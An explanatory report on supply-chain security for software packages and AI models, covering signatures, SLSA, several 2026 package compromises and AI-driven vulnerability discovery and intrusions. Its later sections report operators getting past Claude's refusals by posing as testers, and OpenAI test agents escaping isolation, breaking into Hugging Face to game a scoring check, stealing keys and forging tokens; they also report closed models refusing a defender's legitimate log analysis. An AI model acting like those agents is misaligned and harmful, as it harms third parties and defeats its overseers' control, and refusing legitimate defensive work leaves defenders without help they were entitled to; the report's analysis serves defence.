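Many people run a fine-tuned model or a volunteer's quantized copy instead of the files the original developer signed. Fine-tuning and quantization both change the files, so the developer's signature no longer applies. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a program may also combine a model with adapters and prompt templates from several parties while it runs, and that the number of combinations to sign grows quickly.

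The volunteer can sign the new file, but the signature proves only that the file came from the volunteer. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who had planted a backdoor while quantizing could sign the result just as validly. To show that a copy is faithful, another person would have to quantize the original weights again and get exactly the same file.

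Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see whether this was possible. None recorded everything needed. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, but no repository fully recorded how the publisher had built the quantizing program. GGUF has no standard field for that information, and only 19 of the descriptions named the program's version.

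The build matters because processors round their results. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.69 becomes 1.7 and the answer is 0.10. If it rounds only after both operations, the answer is 0.09. Some builds of llama.cpp combine the two operations and others don't. A tiny rounding difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and with it the bytes in the file.

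The two researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the information in the descriptions, they reproduced one. Once they had the right rounding setting and knew which number format the publisher had used for each tensor, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor. In a separate test, one setting made the two kinds of processor produce the same results for every format tested, with no measurable loss of quality, so most of the problem looks fixable.

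The result of zero out of 198 therefore overstates the problem. No publisher recorded enough for a methodical check, but a patient person who guessed the missing settings could reproduce at least three of the files. All four repositories in the trial also belonged to one publisher, whose habits may not be typical.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything that went into the quantized version: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the build settings, and the tokenizer, template and other metadata. The calibration data, which show the weights that matter most, must also be published. When the researchers recomputed one calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original, and using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

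Anyone could then repeat the quantization, and one person's published result could serve many users. But this check would not help against an attacker who prepares full-precision weights that become harmful only when quantized, because an honest repetition would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

### Signed claims about parents and training data

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than quantization because it needs the training data and much more computing power. CoSAI proposes chaining signatures. The maker of a fine-tuned Heron would sign a statement containing the hash of the new model, the hash of the original and a description of what they did. A user could check that statement, use the second hash to identify the original and check Lakeside's signature on it. If Lakeside later withdrew the original, users could find the models derived from it.

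The user would still have to trust the fine-tuner's account of the step in between. The same applies to the other statements that CoSAI wants publishers to sign, such as a score on a safety test. The signature shows who claimed the score and prevents anyone from altering it undetected later, but it doesn't show that anyone ran the test properly.

Most publishers don't yet name a model's parent or training data, even in an unsigned statement. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6 percent named a parent model and 7.1 percent named their training datasets. Some models that named no parent may have been trained from scratch, but every trained model has training data.

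Developers may have commercial or legal reasons to keep those data secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest a way to make a checkable claim about the data without publishing them. The developer arranges hashes of all the training items in a tree like Rekor's and publishes only the top hash. The developer can later prove that a particular document was or was not among the items, and further cryptography keeps the proof from revealing the others. In their test, building the tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second.

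A newspaper could use such a proof to check whether its articles were on the developer's list, but not whether the list was complete, since a dishonest developer might leave out items it wanted to hide before building the tree. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a regulator could inspect the training, or that special hardware could produce the list while the model trains, but they leave both to future work.

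## Build provenance and malicious packages that were validly signed

Ordinary software already has a standard for the kind of record that Liu and Tsai want for quantized models. Build provenance is a record of the source code and build system that produced a package. Developers call this record a provenance attestation when it is signed.

Suppose Lakeside also publishes heron-tools, a Python package for running its model. The provenance for version 2.1 would contain the hash of the released file, the address of Lakeside's source repository, the exact version of the source code, and the name of the workflow (the automated steps that built the package). A user who expects heron-tools to come from that repository and workflow can reject a file that has no provenance or whose provenance lists a different repository or workflow.

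The record is only as good as the system that writes it. If a program on an employee's laptop writes the provenance, anyone who controls the laptop can write a false one. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF standard, therefore grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | What it demands | What it protects against |
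|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | The producer follows a consistent process, and the build platform automatically records how it made the package. The record may be unsigned. | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong source. An attacker can easily forge the record. |
| Build L2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
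| Build L3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build steps | Tampering during the build |

SLSA recommends level 3 for most software releases, but reaching it usually means making large changes to the build platform.

### Publishing without a stored password

A registry, the site that distributes packages, also has to decide who may upload a new version. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Projects have traditionally kept an access token for the registry in their build system, where it remains valid until someone cancels it. Trusted publishing replaces this with a token that soon expires:

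1. Lakeside tells PyPI, once, that a particular workflow in its repository may publish heron-tools.
2. When the workflow runs, the build platform gives it a short-lived signed statement of its identity, much like the login statement that Sigstore uses.
3. PyPI checks the statement and allows the workflow to upload for a short time.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends trusted publishing because its tokens are short-lived, so a thief has to use a stolen one at once. Trusted publishing also lets projects attach attestations, so users can tell when a release did not come through the usual workflow.

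A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software and their versions. If one version of a package turns out to be malicious, a company can search its SBOMs for that version instead of inspecting every server. SBOMs don't block attacks, and they may leave out a tool that ran only during the build, because they usually cover what goes into the finished product.

In *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) described SBOMs, SLSA and Sigstore as boring but necessary. He was writing about an attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface.

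### LiteLLM and the stolen publishing token

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team found the break-in and replaced its credentials, but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, suggests that the attackers may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

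On March 19, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy through the project's own release pipeline. The advisory's instructions for checking an older version therefore cover both the signature and its date. A version that the project signed on March 1 predates the attack.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who lead LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how running the Trivy security scanner in the build pipeline exposed the project. The pipeline did not specify a Trivy version, and all its steps shared one environment, which also held the project's long-lived publishing credentials. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it did not need them.

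The attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on March 24. Both versions stole passwords and keys from the machines where people installed them. One ran every time Python started, even if the user's program didn't use LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, because PyPI runs the site and recorded when the first report arrived and when it acted. Neither download count measures the number of victims, since automated systems often download the same package many times.

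#### Would required provenance have stopped the attack?

LiteLLM believes the attacker bypassed its pipeline and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. If PyPI had accepted only releases with an attestation from LiteLLM's workflow, the stolen token would not have been enough to publish them. Optional provenance would have helped much less, because the attacker could have left it out.

Trusted publishing would have made the theft less useful. The last malicious Trivy files were taken down at about 01:40 UTC on March 23, and the first malicious LiteLLM version appeared 33 hours later. Unless LiteLLM's pipeline was still running an old copy of Trivy, the attackers had held the token for at least that long. The short-lived token used in trusted publishing would have expired by then. LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing, as has Telnyx, a communications company whose Python package the same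 attackers compromised that week.

Required provenance would probably have stopped the upload that took place, but the attacker might have found another way to publish a malicious release. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attacker also controlled a GitHub account with access to the project's repositories, and used it to close the public report of the attack and make 70 private repositories public. Someone with that access could perhaps have changed the source code or the workflow, and the real pipeline would then have built a malicious release with valid provenance. The compromised scanner might also have taken a short-lived token during a release if it still shared an environment with the publishing step.

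### TanStack and the valid attestations

TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites, already used trusted publishing and had attestations on its packages before it was attacked. On May 11, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in six minutes, and every one had a valid attestation. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote the same day.

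The attacker first proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can do on GitHub. One of TanStack's workflows ran the proposed code before a maintainer had approved it. The code left altered files in a cache, a store of files that later workflows reuse to save time, and the attacker then withdrew the proposal. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files. The attacker's code then ran inside the real pipeline, obtained a short-lived publishing token and sent the malicious packages directly to npm.

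Linsley stresses that the attack depended on a combination of several weaknesses. The workflow that ran strangers' code had no permission to publish, and its author had tried to keep it separate from more sensitive work. But the restrictions did not cover the cache that this workflow shared with the release workflow. A researcher had publicly described this kind of attack in 2024.

TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first malicious package appeared. Linsley considers the project lucky because the attacker's code broke TanStack's tests, which made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker might have continued for hours. TanStack also had to wait for npm's staff to remove most of the packages, because npm does not let a project remove a version that other packages depend on.

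#### Who else it reached

The malware was a worm, meaning that it spread itself. It stole credentials from machines that installed the packages, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. According to SLSA, more than 170 packages were affected.

The infected packages included some from the French AI company Mistral AI that programmers use to connect their software to its models. Mistral (2026) found that a developer's infected device was involved. The infected npm packages did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python package stole credentials from Linux machines. It remained on PyPI for roughly three hours.

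The malicious version of Mistral's Python package did not come from a legitimate build. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the project's repository contained no source code or workflow run for it, and the upload bypassed the usual trusted publishing. A check for the expected provenance should have caught the package. PyPI must have accepted some other credential for the upload to succeed. A project that adopts trusted publishing also needs to cancel its old tokens, or stolen ones will still work.

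The worm also infected two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attacker took a limited number of credentials from internal source code repositories, but that the company found no evidence of access to user data or changes to its software. The repositories contained OpenAI's app-signing certificates, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update by June 12. It found no malware signed with the old certificates. OpenAI had time to make the change because Mac apps also go through a separate Apple check called notarization, and it could block any new notarization with the old certificates.

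### Did SLSA level 3 fail?

Several reports treated the TanStack attack as a failure of level 3, SLSA's highest build level. HeroDevs, a company that sells support for open-source software, wrote that researchers were calling it the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were genuine but that the build platform had never met level 3.

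npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, SLSA explains. Under level 3, one build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, and no build step may reach the platform's signing secrets. The attacker did the first and then obtained the identity token with which the pipeline could sign. SLSA concludes that a platform with proper isolation would have stopped the attack at the cache.

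SLSA is right about its own standard, because the rule on shared caches was already a requirement before the attack. The attack is good evidence that level 2 does not protect a package from an attacker inside the pipeline, which level 2 is not designed to do. We can learn little from it about how well a true level 3 platform would resist a skilled attacker, because TanStack wasn't using one.

The reports were right that a user who checked TanStack's attestations would have accepted all 84 malicious versions, because the attestations listed the correct repository, the correct workflow and GitHub's standard build machines. The user would have had to look up the builder's level separately to learn that it reached only level 2. If security companies got the level wrong, most developers probably would too.

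Level 3 would also leave some attacks open, by SLSA's own account. An isolated platform can faithfully build a package from malicious source code. SLSA's build levels do not cover whether a workflow runs strangers' code, which is how the attacker got in. GitHub's current route to level 3 requires projects to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users must trust whoever controls that workflow.

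Other checks could have helped even at level 2. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alarm for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes. Independent parties can also rebuild a package from the same source on their own machines, which would not have loaded TanStack's altered cache, so their copy would have differed from the malicious one. As with quantized models, this comparison works only if untampered builds produce identical files.

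### When the source code itself is malicious

Less than three weeks later, an attacker changed the source code of packages that Red Hat publishes on npm. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious extension for VS Code, a code editor. The extension gave the attacker control of a GitHub account, which the attacker used on May 29 to push changes to Red Hat's repositories. The changes also altered configuration files to infect the computers of other developers who opened the repository folders.

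The attacker compromised 32 Red Hat packages with the same family of malware used in the TanStack attack. Red Hat disclosed this on June 1, removed the malicious versions and revoked the compromised tokens. The packages are parts of the website where customers manage Red Hat's cloud services. Red Hat found no product that contained a malicious version, and it had not released a new version of the website while the malicious versions were available. Its publishing process would also have removed scripts that run during installation, where such malware often starts.

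Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, citing an analysis by the security company Aikido, reports that the malicious Red Hat packages were released through trusted publishing. They would therefore probably have passed a check of their repository and workflow, as TanStack's would have. But level 3 isolation would not have helped Red Hat, because the build platform was building the source code it had received.

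SLSA has a separate set of requirements for this problem, the Source Track, which calls for a record of how each change entered the source code. The record can show, for example, whether the required reviews took place and who took part. A registry or user could refuse a package whose source lacks such a record. An attacker with one stolen account would then also have to get a malicious change past a reviewer.

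### Which remedies would have worked

Maintainers can isolate their builds and require a second person to approve a change or a release. Users can pin versions, which means specifying exactly which version to install, or wait a few days before installing anything new. The table assumes that users had pinned a good version before the attack and that the waiting period was three days.

| Attack | Isolated builds | Second person's approval | Pinned versions | Waiting period |
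|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Yes, if the scanner could not reach the publishing token | Only if PyPI refused direct uploads | Yes | Yes |
| TanStack | Yes | Yes, if that person approved the finished packages | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral's Python package | No | Only if PyPI refused direct uploads | Yes | Yes |
| Red Hat | No | Yes, if every code change needed it | Yes | Probably |

#### Isolation and approval

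LiteLLM needed simpler isolation than TanStack. TanStack's build platform would have had to stop different workflows from sharing a cache, while LiteLLM only had to separate its scanner from its publishing step. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments.

Approval works only if the approver sees what will be published. At TanStack, the release workflow started after a maintainer had accepted a legitimate change. A second person who approved that run would have found nothing wrong with the change, and the attacker's code would still have published its own packages. Someone who had to approve the finished packages would have seen dozens of unplanned releases. Linsley points out that trusted publishing had no such review for each release. The technology site devtake reports that GitHub, which owns npm, has outlined a plan to hold new packages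 for a review period before release.

PyPI already lets projects that publish through GitHub require a person's approval before the publishing step runs. A project with one maintainer may have no second person to ask, and a larger team may approve releases without much thought if it publishes several a day.

#### Pinned versions

Pinning would have protected a large share of LiteLLM's users. PyPI estimated about 1,700 installations a minute on an ordinary day, or roughly 258,000 over the 152 minutes of the attack. The 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions are 46 percent of that, which suggests that almost half of all installations were fetching the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its dependencies, were not affected because the project had pinned those dependencies.

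Many users install LiteLLM only because another package needs it, so the version they get depends partly on the version requirements set by that package's maintainers. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM in the analysis Willison cites, 88 percent had requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A lock file solves this for an application by recording the exact version and hash of every package it uses, including indirect dependencies.

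The hash matters because a version's name can later point to different code. The attacker who compromised Trivy moved 76 of the 77 version tags on one of its companion components to malicious code. A build pipeline that requested an old version received the malware and then ran the normal scan, so its users saw nothing unusual. Aqua Security reports that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions, perhaps because the attacker locked them after changing them.

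Some people who had pinned the component by its hash were still exposed. Versions of the component from before April 2025 fetched a second component without pinning it, and the attacker had compromised that one too. GCVE therefore lists anyone who ran these older versions during the attack as affected.

#### A waiting period

A waiting period protects users who want updates but don't need them immediately. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown. In its example, the installer refuses any version published within the last three days. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours and the Telnyx versions for 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a three-day wait would have been far longer than necessary for either. It might barely have been enough for the Red Hat attack if the packages appeared as soon as the attacker used the stolen account on May 29, since Red Hat disclosed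 the attack on June 1.

OpenAI was already introducing a minimum age for new packages when the TanStack attack happened. It reports that its new settings would have prevented the download, but the two infected devices had not received them yet.

If everyone waited, somebody would still have to find the malware. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, some of whom may have noticed the malware only because they had installed it. Security researchers also scan new packages as they appear, and an outside researcher found the TanStack attack within half an hour. This suggests that waiting would still help if it became common, though perhaps less than in these cases. An attacker could also write malware that does nothing for the first week. Researchers might still notice it by reading the package's code, but they might miss it if they only watch what the package does.

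When a new version fixes a known vulnerability, a user who waits three days to update stays exposed for three days longer, and a user who pins the old version stays exposed until someone changes the pin. PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with vulnerability scanning so that users can install security fixes without the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools for updating dependencies, exempt security fixes from the waiting period by default.

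## How AI changes the finding of flaws and the breaking into systems

Waiting three days to install an update is much riskier if attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within hours than if they need weeks. AI could shorten that time. It could also help people find previously unknown flaws or carry out an intrusion from start to finish. There is much more evidence for some of these uses than for others. Researchers who find flaws with AI usually publish their results, but attackers rarely disclose their methods, so claims that a particular attacker used AI often rely on guesswork.

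### Finding flaws

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Trend Micro (2026) cites a mid-year forecast of only about 66,000 for all of 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that by late September experts expected 96,000, and that Google's researchers saw the monthly total double from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

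It is harder to say how much of this growth comes from AI. KIberblick quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", but the documented share is far smaller. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combined two lists of flaws found with the help of AI and counted 1,061. The company's other figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of the year, so these flaws would make up only 3 percent even if they all dated from those six months.

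The lists must miss many flaws found with AI, because finders don't have to name their tools. Changes in record-keeping explain some of the growth. VulnCheck itself issued more CVE numbers in 2026, and companies that check add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites, have done the same since 2024. But these changes seem too small to explain why the monthly total doubled within eight months. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) traces the increase to April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. AI is probably the main cause, though nobody has counted its share.

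Microsoft's monthly updates show the same trend. The company fixed more than 600 flaws in July and nearly 1,000 in September, 121 of them rated "critical", according to The Stack (2026). The news site Krebs on Security counted more than 1,400 in October. Microsoft credits AI for the volume. The high numbers are partly good news, because attackers can no longer use these flaws against anyone who installs the updates.

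The additional flaws also appear less serious on average. Trend Micro reports that the share of critical flaws roughly halved as the total grew. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same.

#### The people who read the reports

Someone has to check every reported flaw, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. The security inbox of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, used to receive about nine messages a month and now receives about 70. If each took two hours to check, the work would have grown from 18 hours a month to 140, which is close to a full-time job.

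The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also receive many duplicate reports, because people who run similar AI tools on the same code find the same flaws. Duplicates waste the maintainers' time. They also suggest that a flaw is harder to keep secret while the maintainers prepare a fix, since an attacker with the same tool could find it as easily as the researchers did.

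curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bounty for reported flaws in early 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, later changed his view of AI-assisted reports as their quality improved. This did not necessarily make the work lighter. A maintainer can often dismiss a bad report in minutes, while a good one needs a fix, a test and a new release.

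### Turning a known flaw into an attack

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. For example, anyone who compared the archive loader from the first section before and after its patch could see that the old version accepted file names that led outside the folder. An attacker would still have to work out which file would exploit this and what it should contain. For a complicated flaw, this can take an expert days, but an AI system might do it much faster.

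Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded the first evidence of real attacks on 495 flaws. That equals 1.4 percent of the CVEs published in the same months, and the ratio was still about 1.4 percent in November. The two groups only partly overlap, because 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year.

This share was 2.7 percent in late 2023. Although it has fallen since, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10 percent compared with the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45 percent. Google's much shorter list also grew, with 141 exploited flaws from January to August compared with 127 in all of 2025. Defenders therefore have somewhat more attacks to deal with and far more published flaws to sort through to find the ones that matter.

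So far, attackers have not shown a preference for flaws found by AI. They had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 on VulnCheck's combined list. Many of the 1,061 had been public for only a few months, so that share may rise.

#### Are attackers getting faster?

| VulnCheck's measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |
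| Share exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 in the first half | about 200 |

The median could have fallen from 120 to 80 days without attackers speeding up. It covers every flaw that attackers took up in the period, including very old ones, so it can fall because they took up fewer flaws from years ago. The number exploited within a month hardly changed, although faster exploit writing should show most clearly there. VulnCheck also measures the time to the first known attack, and an attacker may have had a working exploit for weeks before using it, or before anyone noticed.

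Another measure of speed is how soon exploit code becomes public. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found that 4,015 of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, or 19 percent, came with working exploit code from the start. That is about twenty times the number VulnCheck saw attackers exploit within a month, so most of this code apparently led to no known attack in that time.

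Some supposed exploits don't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for flaws in the news. The researchers most often rejected a GitHub repository because it contained no exploit code, only a polished description or a placeholder. Counts of untested public exploits will therefore overstate what AI has contributed.

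One of Google's examples could easily lead people to overestimate AI's role in attacks. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, a program for remote access to computers. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups followed within a week. Greig's account contains no evidence that any of the six groups used AI. Google's researchers wrote that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation, but they called it only "possible" that attackers use AI to analyse fixes and published flaws.

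There is firm evidence that AI systems can do this work. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI describes agents that adapted a published exploit for a recent Linux flaw to the machine they were running on and gained full control of that machine. A criminal with a comparable model without safeguards could presumably do the same, but it is not known how many already do.

### Intrusions carried out by AI

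After exploiting a first flaw, an intruder still has to learn what is on the network, find passwords, move to other machines and pick out the valuable data. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model for this work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators got around Claude's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

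Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify its account. That is a fair criticism of the percentages and of the link to China. But Anthropic could see the operators' instructions and the model's replies, so it had much better evidence that an AI did the work than any victim could have collected.

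Victims and outside observers usually have to infer from an intruder's behaviour whether AI was used. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an attack that the security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The intruder used a known flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code, found cloud passwords on the machine and copied a database in under an hour. Sysdig called the intrusion "AI-agent-led". That may well be right, but speed alone is weak evidence of AI. The attacker who published 84 malicious TanStack packages in six minutes could have done so with an ordinary script.

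### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI intrusion happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in.

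OpenAI (2026) had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left out the filters it uses in its products, to measure the most the models could do. It intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but some got around both restrictions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the investigation under the same title, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers.

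Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. In under 13 hours, they went from a first command on one server to administrator-level control in several parts of the network.

Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). A human intruder might give up after a few dozen failures, but hundreds of agents can easily keep trying different routes. The agents were also fairly careful. According to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, they sent every destructive command to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result.

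#### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation, in July, was that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. METR concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, in which the flaw they had to use could not produce a working attack. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the right flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Their search for ways to fool this check led to the attack on Hugging Face.

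The agents broke into another company's systems to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. They could have submitted their flags and passed.

METR based this account largely on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task or obtaining passwords. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work and relied on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read most of them. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI. The main finding on motive seems well supported, but the exact numbers are less certain.

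#### How the two companies found out

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alarm leads staff to agents misusing an internal store of software packages. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. | |
| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken control of the store, shut it down and revoke the agents' access. Testing resumes on July 7. | |
| July 11–13 | | Agents break in and spread over a weekend. |
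| July 16 | | The company announces that an unknown AI system has broken in. |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data. | |
| July 19 | An alarm about other activity by agents starts an investigation. | |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved, and warn Hugging Face. | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them. |

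A week after the attack ended, and four days after the victim announced it, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. It now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The agents had been leaving one another messages on a message board since May, but in early July OpenAI's incident managers did not understand what the board meant.

Hugging Face did better, with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. This system connected the signals that revealed the break-in, but not in time to stop the agents from spreading. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system did not raise the priority of individual alerts as it should have, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was under way. The company has since changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any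 day of the week.

#### Investigating with an open-weight model

Hugging Face then had to find out what the intruder had done. Its log held more than 17,000 actions, too many to review by hand. At one minute each, they would take one person about seven 40-hour weeks, and many would take longer because the intruder had encoded or encrypted its commands.

The investigators first turned to leading closed models. Analysing an attack required sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one. The text of a single request gives a provider little way to tell an investigator from an attacker who claims to be one.

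Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The investigators used agents based on the model to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face reports that this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log on Hugging Face's own systems.

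Hugging Face used a quantized version published by Nvidia, so the investigators depended on the open-model supply chain during a security incident. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before they need it. A backdoor or an altered chat template in the copy Hugging Face used could have hidden parts of the attack from the investigators.

The episode is good evidence that refusals can obstruct a defender in an emergency, but weaker evidence that open models are better at the task, because Hugging Face has not published a test of how accurately GLM 5.2 read the log or a comparison with a closed model that agreed to do the work. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and OpenAI has since given it access to models with fewer restrictions for security work. Many people have used this incident to argue for defending with open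 models, but that argument needs more support than one investigation can give.

#### Would a format or a signature have helped?

Safetensors would have made no difference to the break-in, because the agents got in through datasets rather than model weights. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets to show previews and prepare them for users. The company found that the intruder had exploited two ways to make a server run code through a dataset. One was a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset, and the other was a template in the dataset's configuration. As with the flaws in Transformers and the libraries that used Hydra, uploaded data determined which code ran. Hugging Face has now closed both routes.

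The file format did matter in another step. OpenAI describes a dataset file that contained no code but referred to data outside the file. When a Hugging Face server followed the reference, it returned some of its own files, including passwords. A safetensors header can only point to positions within the same file, so a dataset format with that restriction would have prevented this leak. But the agents were trying so many routes at once that they might have found another.

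Signing the datasets would not have kept the agents out. The hub accepts datasets from anyone, and the agents uploaded theirs through real users' accounts, with access tokens those users had accidentally made public. If the hub had automatically signed each account's uploads, the signatures on the agents' datasets would have been valid.

Signatures could have been more useful afterwards. Hugging Face checked its own software packages and found them clean, but users had to take its word for this and for the state of the public models. If publishers had signed their models under identities separate from their Hugging Face accounts, users could have checked for themselves that the files had not changed since signing.

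In OpenAI's own systems, one agent replaced a trusted software image, similar to LiteLLM's Docker image, with a version under its control. The replacement kept the trusted name, so a machine that requested the image by name would have received the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A machine that checked the image's signature against the expected signer, or its hash against a known value, would have rejected it.

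But the agents also stole keys that the two companies' systems used to sign access tokens. They used Hugging Face's key to forge a token and download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The server accepted the token because its signature was valid.

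## Signed patches and how they reach users

A fix passes through several hands before it protects anyone. Suppose a researcher finds that heron-tools, Lakeside's invented Python package, can be tricked into saving files outside its own folder when it unpacks a model. If all goes well:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maintainers.
2. They agree on an embargo, a period in which only the people preparing the fix know about the flaw.
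3. One maintainer writes the repair, and another reviews and tests it.
4. On an agreed date, the project signs and publishes the new version with a description of the flaw.
5. Registries, and companies that repackage the software, deliver the new version.
6. Each user installs it.

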